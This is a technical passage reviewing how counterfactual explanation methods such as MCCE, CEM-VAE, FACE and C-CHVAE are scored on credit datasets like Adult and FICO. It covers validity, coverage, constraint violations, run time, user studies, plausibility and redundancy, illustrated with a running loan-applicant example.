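AR-LIME fits a linear approximation to the classifier around the person's record and finds the smallest change that satisfies the approximation, so its answer fails wherever the approximation is poor. In the preprint's comparison on Adult, its success rate of 0.25 is the share of returned counterfactuals that were valid. It returned only 554 for 1,000 people, and 139 of those were valid. Redelmeier and colleagues point this out in a footnote, adding that their table doesn't separate an invalid counterfactual from a missing one.

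In the 2024 paper they report the number of counterfactuals returned, so one can compute all three figures. On FICO, the ranking depends on which one the bank looks at:

| Method | Returned, of 1,000 | Success rate | People with a valid counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCCE | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| C-CHVAE | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| REVISE | 926 | 1.00 | 926 |
| CRUDS | 592 | 1.00 | 592 |
| CEM-VAE | 478 | 0.31 | 148 |
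| CLUE | 99 | 1.00 | 99 |

CLUE has a perfect success rate and CEM-VAE has the worst, but CEM-VAE gave valid counterfactuals to about 50 more people. It also gave 330 people advice that wouldn't work, which may be worse than giving them none. A bank that checks each counterfactual with its classifier can discard the invalid ones, so it should compare methods by $v/n$.

Other papers use these names differently. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi divide by all the people when they compute validity, so AR-LIME's 0.25 would be 0.139 in their tables. Furman and colleagues draw several records per person and define validity as the share of all records that are valid, and coverage as the share of people with at least one valid record. On German Credit they give MCCE a validity of 48.74% and a coverage of 100%, so about half of the records were invalid but every person had at least one valid record.

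The success rate is not very informative for methods that check their own output, such as MCCE, because it is 1 by construction. Any failure lowers their coverage instead.

Coverage also affects the averages of the other scores. Suppose one applicant needs a change of at least 0.1 and another needs at least 0.5. A method that finds the smallest change for both has an average L1 of 0.3. A method that returns a change of 0.2 for the first applicant and nothing for the second has a lower average of 0.2, although its results are worse for both applicants.

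Panagiotou and Ntoutsi compute every score except validity from the valid counterfactuals only, so a method can score well by succeeding only on the easy cases. On a data set about credit card defaults, REVISE found a valid counterfactual for 22% of people, with an average change of 0.226 on the numerical features. C-CHVAE found one for 90%, with an average change of 0.505. REVISE's average change may be smaller simply because the people it found counterfactuals for were the closest to approval.

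Redelmeier and colleagues average over everyone who received a counterfactual, valid or not. A record that stops halfway to approval has a small L1, so it lowers the average and makes the method look better. One could compare the methods only on people for whom all of them found a valid counterfactual, but with CLUE included, that would leave at most 99 of the 1,000 FICO applicants.

In the extreme case, a method that returns the person's record unchanged gets the best possible value, 0, for L0, L1 and number of violations, but its success rate is also 0. Redelmeier and colleagues use this example in the preprint to argue for reading the scores together. They excluded every method with a success rate below 1 or an average of more than 0.5 violations per person, and compared distances only among the rest.

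In *ReLax*, Guo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead plot each method's distance against its share of invalid counterfactuals, where lower is better for both. None of the eight methods they plotted had low values of both, either on 14 medium-sized data sets or on a census data set with about 10 million rows. This plot avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the bank has to decide how much extra distance to accept for a valid counterfactual.

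### Constraint violations

The violation score is the average number of fixed features that a counterfactual changes. If $F$ is the set of fixed features, $x_i$ the record of person $i$ and $e_i$ that person's counterfactual, then

$$\text{violation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in F} \mathbb{1}[e_{ij} \neq x_{ij}]$$

If the bank fixes age and sex, and one of four counterfactuals changes both, one changes only age and two change neither, the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

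The constraint violation score can be no higher than the number of fixed features, so it is hard to compare between data sets. In the 2024 paper, FACE scores 1.40 on Adult, which has two fixed features, and 0.98 on Give Me Some Credit, which has one. The result on Give Me Some Credit is worse despite the lower score, because FACE changed fixed features 98% of the time there, compared with 70% on Adult.

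The score also depends on the list of fixed features. Pawelczyk and colleagues state that they fix age, sex and race in the Adult dataset. Redelmeier and colleagues found that the CARLA library's code didn't fix race, so they left it out of their own list to match.

They also found an error in the code that computes the score and corrected it for the preprint. The table shows results from the CARLA paper, the preprint and the 2024 paper for Adult with a neural network classifier. The CARLA paper's figures are based on 100 people, and the others are based on 1,000.

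| Method | CARLA paper, 2021 | MCCE preprint, 2021 | MCCE paper, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 0.09 | 0.00 | – |
| CEM | 0.66 | 0.00 | – |
| CEM-VAE | 1.82 | 0.00 | 1.38 |
| DiCE | 0.17 | 0.12 | – |
| Wachter | 0.83 | 1.00 | – |
| CLUE | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| REVISE | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| C-CHVAE | – | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| CRUDS | – | 1.29 | 0.00 |

Growing Spheres draws random records at increasing distances from the person's own without changing the fixed features, so its constraint violation score must be 0. The 0.09 in the CARLA paper was therefore an error, which the correction fixed. The correction also lowered CEM's score from 0.66 to 0.00, which would move it from the methods that often break constraints to those that never did in this test.

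The changes between the preprint and the 2024 paper are as large and have a different cause. REVISE, C-CHVAE and CRUDS went from more than one violation per person to none. Redelmeier and colleagues took all three from CARLA both times, so later versions of the library must have started to hold fixed features in place. CEM-VAE's violations rose instead. In the preprint, its results on Adult are the same as CEM's on every score, which suggests that the autoencoder part wasn't working in that run. A violation score therefore applies only to the version of the program that was tested, and a bank should check the version before ruling out a method because of its score.

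In the preprint, Redelmeier and colleagues distinguish immutable features, such as race, which never change, from unactionable ones, which a person can't change directly but which change as a result of something else. A credit score is unactionable but may rise once a person closes some credit lines. They treat both kinds as fixed.

Counting every change to a fixed feature as a violation can favor less realistic counterfactuals. In the FICO dataset, the fixed feature is an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, which will presumably improve if the applicant pays off overdue debts. A counterfactual that includes this improvement scores one violation, while one that combines a spotless payment history with the old estimate scores none, although the second person is less likely to exist. The same problem arises with our applicant's age if a raise of 15 thousand takes five years to earn.

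Rules about direction handle part of the problem. Furman and colleagues let age rise but not fall, and score the share of such rules that the counterfactuals respect. Moving from 40 to 45 is therefore acceptable under their score, but a violation under Redelmeier and colleagues'. However, the rule doesn't require age to rise with experience, so a counterfactual that gives a 40-year-old five more years of experience without changing their age also satisfies it. Penalizing such a record would require a model of which changes cause which.

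### Run time

Let $T$ be the time it takes to train a method's generator and $t$ the time to explain one person afterwards. The average time per person is

$$\frac{T}{n} + t$$

which falls towards $t$ as $n$ grows. With MCCE's times for Adult, 3.8 seconds for the trees and about 0.012 seconds per person, the average is 3.8 seconds for one person, 0.05 for 100 and 0.015 for 1,000. For a generator that trains for 10 hours, the upper limit that Furman and colleagues give for CounterFlowNet, training alone adds 36 seconds per person at 1,000 people. If it then needed one millisecond per person, it would overtake MCCE after about 3.4 million explanations, assuming that the bank didn't retrain its classifier in the meantime.

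Pawelczyk and colleagues report the average time over the people explained, and note that this favours methods with an autoencoder when there are many people. Redelmeier and colleagues, in the preprint, report the time for one person and the time for 1,000. Multiplying the first by 1,000 overestimates the second for methods with a training phase, but underestimates it for Wachter's method on Adult, which took 1.19 seconds for one person and 308 minutes for all 1,000, or 18.5 seconds each. The method succeeded for only 48% of the people, and a failed search presumably runs until it reaches its limit, so the time for one person is a poor estimate of the average.

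In the 2024 paper, Redelmeier and colleagues ran the competing methods on a graphics card, because most of them can benefit from one, and ran MCCE on the processor alone. MCCE was still the fastest on all four data sets, though on FICO the margin was small (15.5 seconds against 16.4 for C-CHVAE).

The largest differences may come from the programming. Guo and colleagues wrote their library, ReLax, because existing ones explain people one after another. ReLax applies each operation to the whole table at once and compiles the steps into a single program. For Wachter's method on Adult, with about 32,000 people, they measured:

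| Program | Seconds |
|---|---|
| CARLA | 1,890 |
| ReLax on a processor | 4.67 |
| ReLax on a graphics card | 3.85 |

The method is the same in all three rows, but the running time differs by a factor of up to 490. Little of this difference comes from the graphics card, since ReLax is about 400 times as fast as CARLA on an ordinary processor. For DiCE the factor was 654. Guo and colleagues estimate that generating explanations for 10 million people would take nearly a week at CARLA's speed, while the slowest method in ReLax took 18 minutes.

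This weakens the case for MCCE's speed, because Redelmeier and colleagues timed its competitors with CARLA. On Adult, C-CHVAE took 86 seconds and MCCE took 15, so C-CHVAE would need to run only about six times faster to match MCCE. CRUDS took 10,018 seconds, a larger gap, though a 490-fold speed-up would nearly close it. MCCE could also be made faster, for instance by sharing candidate tables.

Run times can also leave out training. Guo and colleagues report that CounterNet, a neural network that learns to predict and explain at the same time, handled the 10 million people in 1.71 seconds. Training a network on that much data would take longer, so the figure must cover only generating the explanations.

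### Whether fewer and smaller changes serve people better

L0 and L1 stand in for how much a counterfactual helps someone, but researchers have seldom checked them against people's judgement. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Keane and colleagues in which only 21% of the studies included a user test, and 7% used one to compare methods.

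Choudhury and colleagues began with a pilot study of 20 people on Amazon's crowd-work site. They invented a table of loan applications with five features (income, credit score, employment, education and the amount requested) and trained a decision tree on it. Each participant saw 20 refused applications, each with two counterfactuals, and picked the more acceptable one. One option in every pair was closer by L1 with each feature scaled by its range. The other was closer by a weighted L1:

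$$\sum_i w_i \, \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{Range}_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ was the researchers' guess at how hard feature $i$ is to change.

Participants chose the option with the smaller plain L1 distance in 63.81% of cases, and the one with fewer changes in about 69%. Choudhury and colleagues take this as evidence that the standard scores fail to capture preferences. But both rates beat the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers had picked pairs on which two distances disagree, which are probably harder to predict than most. Their own weights did worse than guessing, at 36.29%.

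The participants' comments suggest why. One participant would rather move from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, but the weights counted the job change as the larger one. Participants also ranked the features differently, so no single set of weights could have suited them all. Several chose an option only because the other one required an implausibly large change.

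Choudhury and colleagues then ran a two-day interview study with about 40 people and built a two-stage model from the results. The model first discards any counterfactual that changes a feature by more than the person would accept. It then picks the remaining one with the smallest weighted L1 distance, using weights estimated from that person's pairwise choices. It predicted the preferred counterfactual with 84.37% accuracy. The model has an advantage over plain L1 because it learns about each person before predicting, but that information seems to be what L1 lacks.

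In the loan example, suppose the applicant finds a raise three times as hard as paying off loans when both changes are the same fraction of their feature's range. The counterfactual with 3 loans and an income of 62 thousand has a weighted distance of 3 × 0.17 = 0.51. The one with 2 loans and an income of 50 thousand has 0.20 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.35 and ranks first, although it changes two features. If the applicant would accept no raise at all, only the counterfactual with 1 loan and the present income remains. MCCE could apply both stages to its candidate table without fitting new trees, but the bank would have to question each applicant first.

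In a 2024 study discussed by Choudhury and colleagues, Tominaga and colleagues found no correlation between people's willingness to accept a counterfactual and its L0 or L1 score. Participants described some counterfactuals optimised for these scores as unrealistic or undesirable.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested more scores. They trained an XGBoost classifier on each of three data sets that a layperson can follow, covering poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals with one existing method and chose 85 with a wide spread of scores. Each of 167 participants rated 12 of them on five questions, such as whether the explanation was plausible and whether it was satisfying, on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). Each counterfactual got about 24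 sets of ratings.

Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five answers and compared the result with seven scores, including the number of changes, L1 and the distance to the five nearest real records. The correlations were generally weak and varied between data sets. Combining several scores in one model didn't reliably improve its predictions and often made them worse.

The study could reliably detect only strong relationships. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per data set, it had an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.5 or more, and a model with seven predictors easily overfits so few cases. The ratings varied little, with an average of 2.10 and a standard deviation of 0.22 across the 85 counterfactuals, perhaps because a single method had produced them all. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a score with a weak correlation would have little practical use. This is reasonable if the score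 is meant to replace user studies, but a weak correlation could still help to compare two methods across thousands of people.

The ratings in the CounterEval data set vary more because its creators deliberately altered some of the counterfactuals. According to *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on eight scales. The counterfactuals were based on the output of existing methods for data sets such as Adult. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) reports an average satisfaction of 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 6. Satisfaction rose with every other rating, including feasibility, consistency and trust. This shows which qualities people associate with each other, but the same people gave all the ratings, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it higher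 on everything. It doesn't show that a computed score can replace any of the ratings.

Participants may also care about which kind of feature changes. Choudhury and colleagues report that Warren and colleagues, in two experiments with more than 330 people, found that counterfactuals with only categorical changes were easier to interpret than those mixing categorical and numeric changes. The Gower distance instead favours numeric changes, because a change of category adds a large distance.

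The best evidence for small changes comes from a study of learning, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022). People played a game in which they fed a group of aliens with five kinds of plant, and a decision tree that they couldn't see determined whether each combination made the group grow or shrink. The game lasted 12 rounds, and after every second round the players saw which choices would have worked better. One group of players saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw the closest one that was also in the training data, which is the same restriction as searching real records instead of synthetic ones.

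Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to learn more, since realistic examples should teach people what the data look like. Of the 100 people recruited, 74 passed the checks for attention and effort, 40 in the first group, which saw the closest counterfactuals, and 34 in the second. But the first group ended with more aliens, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12, though the difference averaged over all 12 rounds was not significant (p = 0.11). The two groups were equally good at naming the plants that mattered, and they rated the explanations about equally helpful, at 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5.

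The players' ratings therefore didn't reflect a difference that showed in their results, which is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask for opinions. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual plausible when it resembles what they did, so a larger jump to a real record felt less plausible. The invented setting may also explain the result, because the players couldn't tell a typical alien diet from an odd one, whereas a loan applicant would probably recognise unrealistic finances.

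## Scoring feasibility and redundancy

Sparsity and distance compare a counterfactual only with the record it explains, so neither can detect an unrealistic one. In the preprint by Redelmeier and colleagues, a neural method called CRUDS turned a 39-year-old in the Adult dataset with an education level of 13 into an 80-year-old with a level of 21, although the highest level is 16. Plausibility scores are meant to catch such records by comparing the counterfactual with other people's records.

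### Distance to the nearest real records

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, the paper that introduced MOC, measured plausibility by the distance from a counterfactual $e$ to its $k$ nearest real records $x^{[1]}, \dots, x^{[k]}$:

$$\text{feasibility}(e) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, d(e, x^{[i]}), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1$$

A lower score is better. They used the Gower distance and $k = 1$, so the score is the distance to the nearest record. Redelmeier and colleagues named it the feasibility score and used the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), $k = 5$ and equal weights. They give its range as 0 to 1, but with 13 features scaled from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance can reach $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$.

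With $k = 1$, a single unusual record can make points near it look plausible. Suppose the bank has one approved 40-year-old with 5 loans and an income of 100 thousand, and no similar customers. A counterfactual with 5 loans and an income of 99 thousand is then 0.003 from a real record by Gower distance. A counterfactual with 3 loans and an income of 62 thousand is equally close, but it lies between two real customers who earn 61 and 64 thousand. With $k = 5$, the first scores 0.243, because its next four neighbours are far away, and the second scores 0.061. The problem is worse when a method minimises the score. Dandl and colleagues show in their 2024 paper on forests that a search for records close to both the person and one real record can end in a sparsely populated gap.

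The result also depends on which real records count as neighbours. Suppose the bank's file holds the ten approved 40-year-olds from before and four refused ones, who all have 3 loans and earn 44, 45, 47 and 49 thousand. The applicant is the one who earns 45 thousand. The table gives the feasibility of four counterfactuals by Gower distance, and two scores explained below.

| Loans, income | Nearest approved record | Five nearest approved records | Five nearest records of any kind | yNN | Redundancy |
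|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 62) | 0.003 | 0.061 | 0.032 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (2, 50) | 0 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (1, 45) | 0 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (0, 70) | 0.107 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 1.0 | 2 |

Among approved customers, (3, 62) is less typical than (2, 50) or (1, 45). When refused customers are counted too, (3, 62) scores best of the four, because the bank refused three of its five neighbours.

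In the preprint, Redelmeier and colleagues used the whole data set as training data, including the people they were explaining. A counterfactual that differs little from the original person therefore has at least one close neighbour in the training data, that person. This may explain why CEM, which treats features as independent, had the same feasibility on Adult as MCCE (0.18), since its counterfactuals had an average L1 distance of only 0.11 from the original people.

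Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, measure how common a record is only within the desired class, because a densely populated region may belong to the class the person is trying to leave.

Adding real records can't move a given counterfactual's nearest neighbours further away, so it can't worsen that counterfactual's score. Yet the baseline that searches real records got worse scores as its data grew. On Adult, this may be partly because the baseline could help only a few people when it had 100 records, and those people probably had common combinations of age and sex. That can't explain the results on Give Me Some Credit, where everyone received a counterfactual from 1,000 records upwards. Between 1,000 records and the full data, the score there worsened from 0.03 to 0.06, while L1 fell from 0.90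 to 0.54. This fits Redelmeier and colleagues' explanation that a larger dataset contains more outliers close to the person.

The number of records and features also affects how far apart real people are, so a score of 0.18 has no fixed meaning. A natural comparison would be the average score of real approved people kept out of the data. If that average is 0.17, a counterfactual scoring 0.18 is about as typical as they are.

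### yNN and agreement between neighbours

The yNN score is the share of a counterfactual's nearest real records that the classifier puts in the same class as it. For $n$ valid counterfactuals $e_1, \dots, e_n$, Pawelczyk and colleagues define it as

$$\text{yNN} = 1 - \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in \text{kNN}(e_i)} |f_b(e_i) - f_b(x_j)|$$

where $f_b$ is the classifier's decision, 0 or 1. They use $k = 5$, as does CARLA's *benchmark example* in the library's documentation. They describe the score as a measure of how much support a counterfactual has from people with the desired decision.

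In the loan example, (3, 62) scores 0.4 because the bank approved only two of its five neighbours. The formula uses distance only to choose the neighbours, so a record can score well however far it is from them. The least typical record in the table, (0, 70), scores a perfect 1. A record with no loans and an income of 500 thousand would also score 1, because its nearest real records all belong to approved customers.

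The preprint's results on Adult show the same thing. CRUDS had a yNN of 1.00 and the worst feasibility score of all the methods, 0.49. C-CHVAE had the best feasibility score, 0.05, and a yNN of 0.02. Its counterfactuals resembled real people, but the classifier had put nearly all of those people in the undesired class.

yNN also depends on how common the desired decision is. In Give Me Some Credit, where 93% of borrowers have the desired label, 12 of the preprint's 14 methods had a yNN of at least 0.88. In Adult, where 24% of people have the desired label, only CRUDS scored that high. yNN can't establish that a method's counterfactuals are less often outliers, though Pawelczyk and colleagues take the higher average yNN of methods that model dependence between features as a sign of this. Redelmeier and colleagues say that yNN measures the classifier's sensitivity, not the counterfactual's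 value.

That sensitivity can still matter to an applicant. If the bank retrains its classifier while the applicant is saving up, a counterfactual surrounded by refused people is probably more likely to lose its approval than one surrounded by approved people.

### Density and outlier scores

One can also score feasibility by fitting a probability model to the real records and computing the density it gives the counterfactual, instead of measuring distances. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark with 14 methods and 18 data sets, does this with a masked autoregressive flow. Like MCCE, this model breaks the joint distribution into a chain in which each feature depends on the earlier ones, but it uses neural networks instead of trees. The score is the log density, so higher is better. Furman and colleagues fit a separate density for each class, using the classifier's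 decisions as labels.

Such a density is defined for continuous features, so categorical features must first be converted to continuous values. Log-densities also depend on the units of the features. Recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds lowers every log-density by about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. This shift doesn't change the ranking of methods on one data set, but it makes averages over several data sets hard to interpret.

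The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density of data around a record with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 means that the record is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. If customers in one region of the data are typically 2 thousand apart in income and a counterfactual is 10 thousand from the nearest of them, its LOF is about 5. Unlike a plain distance, LOF accounts for some groups being more spread out than others. However, it also gives a value near 1 to a record in an evenly sparse region.

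An isolation forest, proposed by Liu, Ting and Zhou in 2008, measures how easily random splits separate a record from the rest. Each tree repeatedly picks a random feature and a random cut-off until every record is alone or the tree reaches its depth limit. Unusual records end up alone after few splits. If $h$ is a record's average number of splits across the trees and $c$ is the number expected for a typical record, the score is $2^{-h/c}$, which is higher for more unusual records. For trees grown on 256 records, $c$ is about 10.2, so a record isolated after 4 splits scores 0.76 and one that takes 14 scores 0.39. Since each split uses a single feature, the method finds extreme values more easily than odd combinations of ordinary ones, such as a 17-year-old widowed professor.

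All these scores depend on how rare the person is. Because age is fixed, an 85-year-old applicant will get a counterfactual aged 85, which has a low joint density whatever the method does with the other features. MCCE's definition of plausibility avoids this because it is based on how common the values of the changeable features are among people with the same fixed features. Tan and colleagues warn that some meaningful cases are rare and that historical data may contain few people from some groups. They recommend reporting results for such people separately.

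### When the scoring model resembles the generator

A density score can favour a method built on the same kind of model. The CEL benchmark scores plausibility with a normalizing flow, and one of the methods it tests, PPCEF, uses a normalizing flow to steer its counterfactuals towards dense regions. Furman and colleagues chose the benchmark's flow because Wielopolski and colleagues, who introduced PPCEF, had found it better than the alternatives. PPCEF gets one of the highest log-densities, partly because it optimises what the benchmark measures, though its counterfactuals may still be realistic.

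In the loan example, MCCE's trees put people with 2 and 3 loans in the same leaf, so they produce (2, 64) and (2, 50) with the same probability, 0.06. But no approved 40-year-old with 2 loans earns more than 55 thousand. If the bank scored plausibility with the same trees, it would give both records the same score and miss the generator's error.

In the benchmark, C-CHVAE, which uses a variational autoencoder, also gets a high log-density, so the score doesn't favour only flows. Furman and colleagues report that SACE, which reuses real cases, adheres most closely to the data, apparently judging by LOF. Different families of scores thus seem to favour different methods, which is a reason to report more than one score. Synthetic data with a known density allows a stronger test, and on such data the forest's density score ranked counterfactuals more accurately than the distance to real records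 did.

The same circularity affects the feasibility score. MOC minimises the distance to real records, and FACE returns real records, so a good feasibility score for either partly follows from the method's design.

### Redundancy

Redundancy counts the unnecessary changes in a counterfactual. Pawelczyk and colleagues compute it by setting one feature at a time back to the person's own value while leaving the others at their counterfactual values. The count goes up by one each time the decision stays the desired one, so a lower score is better.

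For (3, 62), only the income changes, and undoing that change leads to refusal, so redundancy is 0. For (0, 70), the applicant would still be approved if either change were undone alone, so redundancy is 2. Undoing both would restore the applicant's original record, which was refused, so a redundancy of 2 doesn't mean that both changes can be undone together.

The redundancy score can also be too low, because it tests changes one at a time. Suppose a counterfactual raises the applicant's income and changes both their occupation and their education, and the classifier refuses anyone whose occupation and education don't match. Undoing either the occupation or the education change alone leads to refusal, so neither counts as redundant, even though the classifier might approve the applicant with both at their original values. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that they don't check all subsets of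 changes. Checking every subset of 13 changes would mean 8,192 tests, while resetting them one at a time takes 13.

Some printed values can't be right, because redundancy counts needless changes and so can't exceed the number of changed features. On Adult, the preprint gives REVISE an average of 8.15 changed features but a redundancy of 9.17, and CRUDS 8.92 and 11.84. The count of changed features probably ignores tiny differences that the redundancy code treats as changes.

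Redelmeier and colleagues consider redundancy the least important of their scores because it ignores dependence between features. For example, if a counterfactual raises both the applicant's income and their time in the job, and the classifier does not use time in the job, redundancy is 1, which penalizes the counterfactual for a realistic joint change.

Redundancy remains useful as a check on unrelated changes. On Adult, CEM changed an average of 4.94 features with a redundancy of 3.94, so on average only one change per person was necessary. MCCE changed 2.34 with a redundancy of 1.17. In the one MCCE counterfactual shown in the preprint, the method raised the person's capital gain from 2,174 to 5,721 dollars and also altered the census weight, a change that was almost certainly unnecessary. Pawelczyk and colleagues call the score particularly important for methods that treat features as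 independent, and the objection about joint changes hardly applies to those methods.

### The price of plausibility

Plausibility and closeness conflict because there are often few real people near the decision boundary. In the loan example, suppose the bank accepts only counterfactuals with an average distance of at most 0.05 to their five nearest approved records. This rules out (3, 62), whose average distance is 0.061. The closest remaining record is (2, 50), so the counterfactual's distance from the applicant rises from 0.057 to 0.083. Dandl and colleagues suggest such a threshold as one way to control the trade-off.

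Comparisons between methods show the conflict less clearly, because some methods do badly on both scores. Stępka and colleagues report these averages for German Credit, with lower being better for distance and feasibility:

| Method | Distance | Feasibility | Share of people with a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.62 | 4.18 | 0.13 |
| CADEX | 1.38 | 3.74 | 0.97 |
| FACE | 5.05 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
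| Growing Spheres | 7.65 | 5.79 | 1.00 |
| Wachter | 11.67 | 7.29 | 0.37 |

Among the first three methods, greater feasibility comes with greater distance from the person. FACE's counterfactuals are the most plausible, but they are more than three times as far from the person as those from CADEX, which makes small gradient-based changes. Growing Spheres and Wachter's method score worse than CADEX and FACE on both measures, so moving farther from the person doesn't by itself make a counterfactual more plausible. CEM's small distance is measured on only 13% of people, so it may reflect easy cases.

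Plausible counterfactuals may be more likely to stay valid when the classifier changes. Tan and colleagues trained seven classifiers of different types on each data set and generated counterfactuals with a flow that uses a density term to avoid sparse regions. They measured validity as the average share of counterfactuals that the classifiers accepted. Removing the density term lowered validity from 0.90 to 0.82 on Adult and from 0.66 to 0.50 on Blood, a data set with 748 rows. The drop on Adult is uncertain because the result without the density term varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.13), but the drop on Blood is much larger than the variation between runs. The classifiers also disagreed more where the density was lower on Adult, while the pattern on FICO was noisier.

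The requirement can also be too strict. Tan and colleagues define a trusted region as the records whose density in the desired class exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the classifiers agree more, but it moves counterfactuals farther from the person and may leave none that the person can reach.

### Why plausibility should not be maximised

In his doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) calls "inducing plausibility at all costs" a misguided paradigm. He argues that explanations should show what the model does, and that a method returning only plausible records can make people trust an untrustworthy model.

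Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a neural network that has learned to approve anyone with nine or more loans, because no such customer appeared in the training data. The applicant could get approved by taking out six more loans. MCCE would almost certainly never find this counterfactual, since it draws the number of loans from approved customers. It would return something like (3, 62), and the network would look reasonable. The bank's auditors would learn more from the counterfactual with nine loans, because it exposes the network's flaw.

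Altmeyer proposes prioritising faithfulness, meaning consistency with the model's behaviour, over plausibility. Besides the data, his method uses what the classifier has learned about the desired class and how certain its prediction is. If the classifier has learned sensible patterns, its faithful counterfactuals should also be plausible, and if they are implausible, the problem is in the classifier. Altmeyer also uses faithful counterfactuals to train models to produce plausible ones.

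Dandl and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own goal, suggesting that a counterfactual should perhaps leave the region covered by the data if that is the only way to reach the desired class.

The argument is convincing for audits but weaker for advice to applicants. A refused applicant can't use the information that having nine loans would have led to approval, and nearly any neural network makes strange predictions somewhere outside its training data. A bank could run one search restricted to plausible records for its customers and an unrestricted one for the people who check the model. It should not present the results of the restricted search as evidence that the model is sound.

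### From a plausible record to a plan

A plausible record describes someone who could exist, but the applicant may be unable to become that person. Among the ten approved 40-year-olds, those with more loans earn more, but taking out a loan doesn't raise income. The pattern arises because the bank requires a higher income from people with more loans, so people with many loans and low incomes aren't approved. MCCE learns this pattern when it conditions on the decision. The pattern helps it generate valid rows, but doesn't show how an applicant's actions would change their record.

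Predicting how a change in one feature affects the others requires a causal model. Suppose every extra 5 thousand of income lets the applicant pay off one loan. A raise to 50 thousand then leaves the applicant with 2 loans and leads to approval. This single action is enough, and it is smaller than the raise to 60 thousand that the closest one-feature counterfactual requires. Now suppose the better-paid job is far away and the applicant has to borrow money for a car. A raise to 60 thousand then comes with a fourth loan and a score of 20, and the bank refuses. The same bank records could be consistent with both cases.

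Karimi and colleagues developed this approach, called causal recourse, which recommends actions instead of records. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that Karimi and colleagues showed it finds the set of actions requiring the least effort if the true causal model is known. In practice the model is likely to be wrong, and the guarantee is then of little use. Majumdar and Valera (2024) explain that experts can often draw a graph of which features affect which, but that the exact equations are generally impossible to know. They add that earlier approximations of these equations were not accurate enough for advice to individuals. Pawelczyk and colleagues left causal methods out of their library for this reason. The plausibility scores above cannot supply the missing causal information because they use only records of people as they are.

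An action that gets the applicant approved may not make them a better borrower. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup distinguish acceptance, where the classifier gives the desired decision, from improvement, where the outcome the classifier tries to predict gets better. The bank's rule counts loans and ignores their size. If the applicant merges three loans into one of the same total, their record becomes (1, 45) and the bank approves, but they owe as much as before and are no more likely to repay. The counterfactual is still valid, close, sparse and plausible, with a redundancy of 0.

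If many applicants did this, the bank would lose money and presumably retrain its classifier, which could make the advice useless to later applicants. Altmeyer finds that minimising the cost to each individual neglects these hidden harms to others.

Dandl and colleagues suggest training their forest on the true outcome instead of the classifier's decision, so that its records would show how to improve that outcome. The classifier might then reject some of those records. The past customer with 3 loans and an income of 45 thousand who repaid everything would count as a good example, even though the bank has just refused an applicant with an identical record.

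## What the comparisons between methods found

When Pawelczyk and colleagues released the CARLA library in 2021, they used it to compare 11 methods on 100 people. No method scored best on every measure, and methods that model how features depend on each other changed more features than methods that treat them as independent. Redelmeier and colleagues took the competing methods for both of their MCCE comparisons from CARLA. The three sets of results therefore share much of their code, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between results from separate programs would be.

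### MCCE against CARLA's methods in 2021

For the preprint, Redelmeier and colleagues explained the first 1,000 people with the undesired decision in Adult and in Give Me Some Credit. The classifier was a neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units, and MCCE drew 50,000 rows per person. CARLA supplied 12 rivals, two of them versions of FACE, and the search through real records served as a baseline. On Adult, MCCE never had the best score alone:

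| Score | MCCE | Best value | Methods with a better score than MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed (L0) | 2.34 | 1.43 | AR-LIME, DiCE |
| Distance (L1) | 0.32 | 0.11 | CEM, CEM-VAE, Wachter |
| Feasibility | 0.18 | 0.05 | C-CHVAE, FACE, REVISE, Wachter, baseline |
| yNN | 0.39 | 1.00 | CRUDS, CLUE, DiCE, AR-LIME, baseline, FACE, REVISE |
| Redundancy | 1.17 | 0.00 | AR-LIME, DiCE |
| Constraint violation | 0.00 | 0.00 | None |
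| Success rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| Minutes for 1,000 people | 39.5 | 0.2 | Growing Spheres, baseline, DiCE, CEM, CEM-VAE, C-CHVAE |

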